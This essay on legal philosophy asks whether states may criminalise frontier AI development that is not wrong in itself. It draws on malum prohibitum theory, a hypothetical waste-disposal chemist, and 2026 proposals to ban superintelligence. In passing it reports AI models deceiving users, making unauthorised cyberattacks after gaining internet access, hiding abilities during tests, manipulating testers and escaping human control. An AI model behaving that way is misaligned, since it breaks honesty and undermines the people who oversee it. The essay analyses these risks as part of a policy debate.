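# Can a State Ban Hazardous Technology Development That Is Not Wrong in Itself?

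## What does it mean to ban something that is not wrong in itself?

Modern states make crimes of many acts that do not seem morally wrong, especially when they regulate complicated industries. Philosophers of law have long disagreed about whether states may do this, and Lee and Sarch (2023) discuss this disagreement for criminal law in general in *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*. Members of the US Congress created a large test case in September 2026, when they introduced bills to pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence and to ban its most powerful forms outright. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The engineers these bills would stop are doing lawful work, most with good intentions, so a state needs a different justification for forbidding that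 work than it has for forbidding murder.

Lee and Sarch introduce the problem through an invented chemist, Rhea, who has spent several decades disposing of hazardous waste for mining companies. She now runs the waste unit at Big Bore Inc., which begins to dispose of a new waste called "stinkum". Stinkum causes skin burns and cancer if workers mishandle it, but the right chemical process makes it inert, and Rhea has designed and run such processes many times. The law requires a permit, which is laborious to get, and Rhea goes ahead without one because she has no patience with paperwork she thinks is pointless. Her disposal is entirely safe and exceeds industry standards. But she has committed a federal crime, and she faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000 for every day of the violation.

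Stinkum is made up, but the statute is real. It is the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a US law on hazardous waste. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*, the US environmental regulator's list of offences, defines Rhea's crime as knowingly treating, storing or disposing of a hazardous waste without a permit. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that she endangered anyone. Danger is an element only of a separate crime, "knowing endangerment", which the U.S. Code's section *Federal enforcement* defines as breaking the same rules while knowing that this puts someone else in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum sentence for that crime is fifteen years. A defendant can escape the charge by showing that the endangered person consented to a foreseeable hazard of the job. Rhea doesn't need that defence, because she endangered nobody.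 Congress has also changed the maximum sentence for her own crime, which was two years before 1984.

### Wrong in itself, or wrong because forbidden

Lawyers use two Latin terms to distinguish what a poisoner does from what Rhea does. Conduct is *malum in se* (plural *mala in se*) if it is morally wrong whatever the law says, as murder, theft and rape are. It is *malum prohibitum* (plural *mala prohibita*) if it is wrong, if at all, only because the law forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of driving from north to south down a narrow street, which is not wrong until a regulation makes the street one-way in the other direction. Lee and Sarch recount that the distinction once set a constitutional limit on the king, who could grant exceptions to *mala prohibita*, since they were in theory his own creation, but could not authorise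 anyone to commit a *malum in se*. Permits still follow that pattern, in that an official can issue one for stinkum but not for murder.

Lee and Sarch classify an act by what explains why it is wrong. If the law plays only an incidental part in the explanation, filling in the details of a wrong that exists anyway, the act is *malum in se*. This can be true even of an act that was impossible before the law existed. Nobody could lie on Form 1040, the US income tax return, before there was a Form 1040, yet lying to the government on a solemn declaration is wrong in itself. If the law is "substantially and ineliminably" part of the explanation, the act is *malum prohibitum*. Rhea's missing permit is in this second category, and so is a US trader's failure to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, because no one would have thought the trader's silence wrong without the reporting scheme.

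The same test applies to offences under a hypothetical AI law. Lying to the regulator about the size of a company's computers would be a *malum in se*, even if the regulator were new. A company that trained its model without permission, but told the truth and took every sensible precaution, would be much more like Rhea.

The definition includes "if at all" because a *malum prohibitum* may not be wrong. Lee and Sarch say only that it "purports to be wrongful" because of the law. Legislators who make an act criminal presumably think it is wrong, but they may be mistaken. So calling Rhea's act a *malum prohibitum* doesn't establish that she did wrong by ignoring the permit rule. It means only that, if she did, the rule must be part of the reason.

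Jeremy Bentham dismissed the distinction in 1776, joking that it, "being in Latin, has no sort of occasion to have any meaning to it". The philosopher of criminal law R. A. Duff quotes the joke in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* and replies that one can draw the line tolerably clearly without being able to draw it sharply every time. That seems right, but hazardous technology will produce many unclear cases. Lee and Sarch discuss the legal scholar Youngjae Lee's suggestion of splitting an offence into components, which helps with some of them. When someone drives dangerously and above the speed limit, the danger is the *malum in se* component and exceeding the limit is the *malum prohibitum* one. Lee and Sarch are wary of this, since it is unclear whether such a driver has done one thing or two, and they keep to clear-cut examples where they can, which a legislature writing rules for a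 whole industry cannot do.

### Why forbid it, and why punish it?

Rhea's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is why the state may forbid people to dispose of stinkum without a permit. The second is why it may punish Rhea, who did so and hurt nobody.

A good reason to ban an act is not enough to justify convicting someone of it. Duff discusses an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a government wants fewer stabbings and concludes that people in general need to stop carrying knives in public. The government can admit that most people who carry a knife are doing nothing wrong, because its reason for the rule is the combined effect of thousands of people carrying knives. A conviction, however, concerns one person. On Duff's account, criminal law inflicts punishments and not just penalties. A punishment censures the defendant for a culpable wrong, while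 a penalty, such as a parking fine, is imposed for breaking a rule and carries no censure. The government's figures on stabbings can therefore support the ban without showing that a particular defendant deserves condemnation.

Confusing these questions leads to two bad inferences, both of which appear in arguments about technology. The first is that if people have done nothing wrong, the state may not stop them. The second is that if the state has good reason to stop an activity, anyone who carries on is a criminal. Under the waste statute, the government can order Rhea to stop, ask a court for an injunction or charge her firm a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, all without convicting anyone. A person could consistently support all of these measures and oppose the prison term, and anyone who holds the traditional view that only morally wrong conduct may be a crime has a reason to hesitate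 over the prison term.

### Bans, licences, liability and taxes

A prohibition is a legal rule that forbids an activity, whatever the sanction for breaking it. In everyday language, a "ban" is a prohibition that leaves no legal way to continue the activity. A state concerned about stinkum has other tools, and each would affect Rhea differently.

The state could tax disposal. Rhea would pay and proceed, and no one could say she ought not to have done it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a criminal fine and a tax may both aim to make some conduct rarer, but only the fine does so by treating the conduct as wrong.

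A state could rely on liability, the rule that whoever causes harm pays for it. Rhea would then need no one's permission, and since she harms nobody, she would never pay damages. The injured person brings the case, and the damages depend on the size of the injury. Rhea could also insure herself against damages, whereas insurance against a criminal fine would defeat the fine's purpose, which is to hurt the offender. For a competent chemist, this is the most attractive arrangement. But liability applies only after the harm is done, so the promise of damages is not worth much if the worst accident could ruin more people than any firm could compensate, or leave nobody to sue.

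Or the state could require a licence, as it does in the example. Only people whom an official has approved may then dispose of stinkum. A ban would make no exception for approved people, so Rhea's skill would make no difference. Some licence rules are also proxy offences, in which the legislature forbids something easy to detect in order to prevent something hard to detect.

Rhea's situation is milder than the one a ban creates, because she could have filled in the form. Someone equally competent whose work the state has banned has no such option, and the ban has to be justifiable to that person.

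The American AI proposal combines these tools. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise their bill as a ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, plus a pause on other advanced development until a new federal regulator is running. After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The bill therefore offers no route to authorisation for superintelligence, but models just below it would go through what Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes as a permitting process. A laboratory that trained such a model safely but without authorisation would be in almost the same position as Rhea.

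### Training a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems on data rather than programming them line by line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, they first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. They then run the data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections each time the network makes a mistake. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which needs less computing power and more human labour, developers refine the system with further examples and rewards for good outputs. Acquiring the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of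 dollars. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

All this is legal, and in the United States it requires no federal permit. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary testing scheme for companies. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The work also has good uses, for instance in medicine and teaching, and almost a billion people use the products.

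The developers nonetheless describe it as dangerous. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The *International AI Safety Report* found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a critic of these companies, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

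The developers are mostly describing a hazard, meaning a capacity to cause harm. A drum of stinkum is a hazard even in Rhea's care. An actual injury, such as a worker's burns, is a harm. AI has already done some harm (AP reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks), but the catastrophes the proposed bans are meant to prevent have not happened and may never happen.

The comparison with Rhea favors AI developers in two ways. First, Rhea knows how to make stinkum inert, and no AI developer can claim as much about its models. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, that new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. Second, Rhea is getting rid of a hazard that someone else produced, so banning her work completely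 would leave the stinkum in its drums. Training a frontier model creates a new hazard, which a ban would prevent. A ban is therefore harder to justify in Rhea's case, and if the state can justify stopping a developer as careful and competent as she is, it can more easily justify stopping developers who are less so.

### What "morally neutral" means

Calling frontier AI training morally neutral means claiming that it would not be wrong if no law prohibited it. A competent team can do it without violating anyone's rights. The claim of neutrality applies to the type of activity, so a particular team can still do it wrongly, for example by stealing data or hiding a dangerous test result.

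An activity that is not wrong in itself can still be harmful. Disposing of Stinkum is morally neutral, for example, even though Stinkum causes cancer. Developers can also be criticized for work that is foolish, greedy or recklessly hasty, even if it is not the kind of wrong that murder is. And breaking a ban may be wrong even if the banned activity was not. Once the one-way sign is up, a driver who ignores it may be doing something wrong that she was not doing the day before, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia insists, someone has to show this rather than assume it.

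Even in this narrow sense, the claim is open to challenge. Rhea exposed no one to danger, but a company that builds a product it thinks might go catastrophically wrong may be exposing everyone to danger without asking them. Some philosophers hold that imposing such a risk is a wrong even if no harm follows.

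## Which bans on AI development have been proposed, and on what grounds?

People who want to stop advanced AI development seldom say whether they think the work is wrong in itself. They call it dangerous, object that nobody asked the public, and accuse the companies of breaking laws and promises, often in the same press release. The reason for a ban matters because each of these would justify stopping different people.

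Four examples from 2025 and 2026 show the range of proposed bans. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill with the 20-year prison terms. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026, S.4214) would halt the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. The Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, is a short appeal with tens of thousands of signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty, the most detailed of the four proposals.

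| Proposal | What it forbids | How it defines the target | How long it lasts | Sanction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Developing or deploying superintelligence; for a time, developing other advanced AI | Superintelligence by what it can do; advanced AI by training compute (10^25 operations or more) | Permanent for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new federal department has staff and rules | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | Humans could lose control of the systems |
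| S.4214 (March 2026) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | By use, or by electrical power and equipment | Until Congress passes laws on safety, work and energy that expressly end it | No criminal penalty; inspections, subpoenas, conditions on later permits | AI threatens safety and jobs |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | No definition in the call itself | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None | Safety and public consent |
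| Draft agreement (November 2025) | Training above 10^24 operations; research that leads towards superintelligence | By training compute, number of chips and type of research | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially decades | National laws; sanctions and visa bans against states | Human extinction |

### What the proposals would stop

Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September. They introduced it on 23 September, still without a number, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* both give 3 September as the date of introduction. However, the press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar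 to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. Tom's Guide later reported that the bill was in committee. It will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the release of 23 September. In the summary that accompanied the announcement, Sanders and Casar defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in "a broad range" of mental tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. They added a second test, whether a system could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. The September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar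 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, replaces "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and "a broad range" with "most domains". *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text in similar terms to the later release.

These edits substantially change what the ban would cover. Under the first wording, an AI that only matched people at a wide range of office work would have counted as superintelligence, and the developers are trying to build such an AI. Under the second, it would be legal, subject to the rules on advanced AI, unless it met the disempowerment test. It is also unclear whether anyone could apply either wording to a real model.

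The temporary pause would affect more people sooner. According to Stan, it covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold less than a tenth of what the largest runs probably used in 2025. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs he expected from the technology.

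The bill has a category of "precursor" abilities between superintelligence and ordinary advanced AI. Roll Call reports that these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, and that the bill would ban systems that have them. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The difference could be large in practice. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models already lie to their users, so a literal ban on deceptive AI would affect products that people use today.

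The draft treaty is much stricter about computing power than the American bill. It would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the bill's pause threshold but about four times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

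A limit on computing power also weakens with time, since better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore restrict research too, including research that might help someone evade inspection. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is a specialised AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) That rule could apply to a university department with no interest in superintelligence. People could still use existing AI systems, and training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

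Sanders's earlier bill would pause the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It defines an AI data center as a site used to develop or run AI models at scale, or any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or computer racks that use very large amounts of power. The second part of the definition doesn't mention AI, so it would cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, and the owner could not upgrade it. Like a proxy offence, the bill restricts an activity that inspectors can see from outside, construction, in order to slow AI development, which they can't, but it does so without creating an offence. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports that the bill's sponsors wanted to give Congress time to write federal rules for AI.

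### When the bans would end, and how the state would enforce them

The conditions for lifting a ban often show its purpose better than the speeches in its favor. Scher and colleagues would lift theirs once developers could build superintelligence safely, which fits a ban meant for safety. The Statement on Superintelligence, as S.4214 quotes it, requires both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", so a system that every scientist considered safe would still be banned until the public supported it.

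S.4214 has the longest list of conditions for ending its moratorium. Congress would first have to pass laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. They would have to let local communities reject data centers and require any that were built to provide union jobs. Finally, one of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Proof that AI was perfectly safe would satisfy only a small part of this list. The bill also requires the Commerce Secretary to block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Congress.wiki's page on the bill, *artificial intelligence data center moratorium act 119s4214*, records no progress since Sanders introduced it on 25 March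 2026.

The Sanders–Casar bill has the most severe sanctions of the American proposals. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter permanently. Individuals would face a sentence of up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

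Who would risk prison is less clear. Tom's Guide reports that the prison term applies to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly, and that the government could seize intellectual property and assets connected to a violation. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar mentions neither detail and applies the penalties to any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway without good reason. If Tom's Guide is right, a manager who made an honest mistake about what her model could do would not go to prison, and an ordinary engineer on her staff might not be liable at all. That would make the bill much easier to defend than its headline penalty suggests.

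The draft treaty deals mainly with states. Its members would forbid the dangerous research in their own law and use sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls to put pressure on countries that stayed outside the treaty. If necessary, they would disrupt a superintelligence project. Verification gets far more attention than punishment because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

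### Danger, consent and wrongdoing

Scher and colleagues give the fullest argument from danger. An AI model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numerical weights, which are set automatically during training. No one can read those weights to find out why a model made a choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If developers used today's training methods to build something much more capable than people, and it pursued the wrong goals, people might be unable to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues conclude that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

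The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. Scher and colleagues support it partly with a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, so most respondents gave a lower chance. But their argument does not depend on any developer being at fault, and a state needs this kind of reason to stop people who have done nothing wrong. A careful laboratory and a careless one would both be working with weights they can't read. Scher and colleagues also describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each may fear that if it stops, the others will carry on.

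Some objections to AI development concern consent rather than danger. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," Sanders said in the Senate office's September release, which also objects to leaving the decision to a handful of companies. Someone could agree with this and still think superintelligence is fairly safe. A public vote to build it would meet the objection without reducing the danger. A ban based on danger would have to be justified even if most people wanted superintelligence. The consent objection therefore supports a public decision about AI, which might or might not be a ban.

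The same release also accuses the developers of wrongdoing. It says that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta illegally hacked into other companies' computers, and that none of the three has taken "meaningful steps" to keep its promise to stop or pause. If these charges are fair, they are a good reason to investigate those companies, and perhaps to stop trusting voluntary promises, but a poor reason to forbid the work to a new laboratory that has not hacked anyone or made such a promise. An intrusion by an AI system is also not automatically a wrong by its developer. According to MeriTalk, Meta's case followed a testing misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, which might have been negligence or bad luck.

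Sanders and Casar combine objections to the developers' power and to the technology's danger when they describe their bill as legislation "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". If a public laboratory with salaried scientists and an elected board took over the work, an uncontrollable machine would be just as dangerous, and the bill would still forbid developing it, since under it "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence. If the oligarchs kept their companies but learned to control their machines, the complaint about their power would remain, as an argument for taxes, antitrust law or public ownership. The case for the prohibition therefore depends on the machines, and the word "oligarchs" adds nothing to it. The word does make 20 years in prison sound deserved, which is a reason to be careful with it, because a billionaire's wealth is no evidence of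 a crime and the penalties might fall on people who aren't billionaires.

The reasons given in S.4214 are even more mixed. Its opening findings concern ten business leaders and scientists, and the bill gives the personal fortunes of five, from Bill Gates's $101 billion to Elon Musk's $826.6 billion. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out" appears in the same list as Amazon's reported plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Some of these findings concern who gets the money rather than danger to life, consent or wrongdoing.

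Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who presented the bill with Sanders, gave a similar mixture of reasons. WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction* quotes her on immigration agents who work with AI companies to surveil Americans, people who use AI to make sexual deepfakes of women and children, and data centers that push up electricity bills. The deepfakes are serious wrongs committed by users, while higher bills can result from innocent construction. A moratorium on new data centers might help with the bills, but people could still make deepfakes using existing ones.

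A justification for a ban has to apply to everyone the ban restricts, and only the argument from danger applies to every developer these bills would stop. That doesn't show that the bills are bad, since legislators need votes and people who disagree about why AI development should stop can still vote for the same text. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others may support a halt without sharing their worry about AI takeover.

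### The political case for and against

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill mainly argue that the state already regulates less dangerous things more strictly. Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and he told reporters that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk. Some people whose work the bill might stop support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

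These endorsements make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology. They are a weaker answer to a colleague who wants to continue, because Cerón Uribe can give up only his own freedom to build superintelligence.

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of a ban, and he argues that AI is a race. According to Roll Call, he said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports his promise to the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He said his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was using "superintelligence"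 as a new name for AI in general, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, so it is hard to know whether he meant to endorse what Sanders wants to ban.

The argument about the race is still serious, and advocates of a ban accept part of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They therefore favor a treaty that includes China, while Trump sees the rivalry as a reason to go faster. This disagreement about China is largely about how dangerous the technology is. Going faster makes sense if the winner will control what it has built, but if it won't, as Sanders and Casar fear, it gains very little by arriving first.

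A narrower objection is that the United States should not stop alone. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the government to seek such agreements and use export controls, but it would not delay the domestic pause until agreements were reached. The sponsors overstate their case on this point. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down. Both had said they would favour slowing down if others did too. Their statements support something like the draft treaty, but they are little indication of whether either man would back a moratorium in one country.

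Others object to the drawbacks of a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also grant that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". They think superintelligence is the exception because the alternative is worse, but a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would weigh the same drawbacks and reach a different conclusion. Some people who share the fear want something short of a ban. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

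Another objection is that one can't ban what does not exist. It appears in a reply in the magazine *Persuasion* to Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by the technology blogger Ganglani (2026), who writes that the bill bans "a destination" and then criminalises the work leading to it. Taken literally, the objection fails, because a ban on building something forbids actions that people can take or refrain from before the thing exists. If the product would be catastrophic, it would be too late to ban it after it was built.

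A stronger version of the objection is that a developer who can't tell which training run will produce superintelligence doesn't know which run the law forbids. Ganglani reasonably calls enforcement "a forecasting problem". Sanders and Casar could answer that the pause depends on training compute, which a company can measure. But the pause is temporary, and it stops many systems that nobody claims are superintelligent. Under the permanent ban, the company and the prosecutor would both have to judge a system by what it might be able to do.

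## Is building a hazardous technology really morally neutral?

Rhea endangered nobody when she disposed of stinkum, so her work is easy to call morally neutral. AI developers' work is harder to call neutral if their own warnings are right. A ban on it would then be more like the law against drunk driving than like the permit rule Rhea ignored.

### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. His passenger is travelling with her two closest relatives, and he asks her whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares this with the choice facing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in August 2025, when he was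 deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Häggström thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had: nobody could tell Altman the probability of a catastrophe; the possible losses included every human life, though the possible benefits were also much larger than five minutes; and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he might put at risk.

The fact that no such catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 doesn't answer the objection. A taxi driver who jumps the bridge without asking his passengers has treated them badly even if he lands safely. Similarly, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue in *Ethical risk for AI* that a reckless driver who harms no one may still have done wrong.

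Häggström also compares OpenAI's report on an earlier model, GPT-4, with three physicists' study of whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In both documents the writers judged the disaster unlikely and called for further research. The physicists' colleagues tested the bomb anyway, and OpenAI released the model. These people were competent and many of them no doubt meant well, but if Häggström is right, that did not entitle them to risk everyone else's lives.

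But a right to refuse every risk would be unworkable. Informed consent works in medicine because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, whereas nobody can opt out of a technology that affects the whole planet. Häggström borrows a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person has a veto, a single objector can stop any large project, but if people have anything less, they can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then a mistake to speak of informed consent. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it, but he sees nothing like that at present.

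On Häggström's view, the companies act wrongly partly because they go ahead before the public has decided. A public vote to go ahead would answer this complaint, as it would Sanders's objection about consent, whereas no vote could authorise a poisoner. The wrong is therefore closer to Rhea's missing permit than to murder, except that going ahead would be wrong even if no law required a permit.

Häggström judges the leading companies' work "morally impermissible" as long as they can't give meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He doubts that their safety tests can provide such guarantees. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a clever enough model might hide its abilities during a test, and a very persuasive one might manipulate the staff who are testing it. He is condemning development under present conditions. His judgment wouldn't apply to a laboratory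 that could give real guarantees, and he leaves open whether someone could one day do the same work innocently.

### Power over the people who bear the risk

A second complaint concerns who decides. Douglas and colleagues observe that for any risk, someone makes the decision, someone benefits and someone is exposed. A solo mountaineer is all three. The difficulty arises when the people exposed depend on someone else's decision. Republican political theorists (no relation to the American party) call arbitrary power over another person domination. They count power as arbitrary when no effective, publicly known rules constrain it, so a master dominates his slave even if he treats him kindly.

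Douglas and colleagues apply this idea to risk with an example from the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm, in which a company runs driverless taxis in a suburb. The passengers depend on the company, but they chose to ride and can hold it to account. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to share the road with the taxis. They can campaign to make the taxis illegal, but apart from the traffic laws they have no control over how the cars behave. The company therefore dominates them, even if its cars never hit anyone.

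Douglas and colleagues don't discuss superintelligence, but the example fits it well. Chatbot users are like the passengers, and everyone an uncontrollable system might kill is like the pedestrians. A factory owner who pollutes a river can live upstream, but developers whose machine killed everyone would die too. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, though they are still deciding for eight billion other people.

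Domination can be remedied without a ban, though. Douglas and colleagues think that laws and duties of accountability can stop dependence from turning into domination. The complaint about domination is strong in the United States, where a company needs no federal permit to train a frontier model. A strict licensing system would remove much of that complaint, even if the models were just as dangerous. The complaint is also partly about legislators, who could have written the rules and haven't.

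### A crime of endangering humanity

The political theorist McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, goes further and proposes a new international crime, postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". A person would commit it by creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out the species if it continued, even if nobody had died yet. McKinnon compares the offence to drunk driving, where a prosecutor has to prove that the driver had too much alcohol in his blood, but not that the trip would have ended in a crash.

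On her account, the danger is bad because it damages human security. Being safe today is worth little to people who can't expect to be safe tomorrow, and the same will be true of people not yet born.

One of McKinnon's invented cases is close to hazardous research. A fossil fuel corporation quietly pays scientists to develop a method of cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere. Governments facing dangerous warming pay the corporation to use it, and temperatures stabilise. Within fifty years a financial crash destroys the corporation, the cooling stops abruptly, and temperatures rise far enough to threaten civilisation. The scientists might have been as careful and well-meaning as Rhea. McKinnon says she is not trying to settle who was at fault, and she doesn't argue that any actual conduct qualifies as postericide.

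McKinnon lists AI among possible technological catastrophes, but it fits her account awkwardly. She adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's test for when to act against an enormous danger without knowing its precise probability. The test requires, among other things, that people understand well how the disaster would come about, and she places AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence and theory than for climate change.

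The larger problem is McKinnon's definition of recklessness, which requires that people impose an impermissible danger, knowing that it is impermissible and knowing the reasons against it. So someone has to establish that a danger is impermissible before anyone can be guilty of recklessly creating it. McKinnon gives a reason to punish a developer who knowingly creates an impermissible danger, but she doesn't show which dangers are impermissible. A similar proposal, for a crime of "omnicide", would not help, because *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* defines omnicide as the intentional destruction of humanity, and a developer who fears causing a catastrophe doesn't intend one.

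### Which replies excuse, and which permit?

Developers have several replies to the charge that they act wrongly, but some may only excuse their work rather than show that it is permissible. A driver who speeds to get a dying man to hospital may be acting permissibly. A nurse who injects a poison that someone else has labelled as medicine acts wrongly, but her excuse means that no one should blame her. The difference matters for a ban because the nurse's excuse is no reason to let her give a second dose.

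The most familiar reply is that everyone imposes risks on other people without asking, as drivers do every day. Häggström agrees, and adds that even crossing the street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk, ordinary life would be impermissible. If developing AI were like driving, this reply would show that the work is permissible and not merely excusable.

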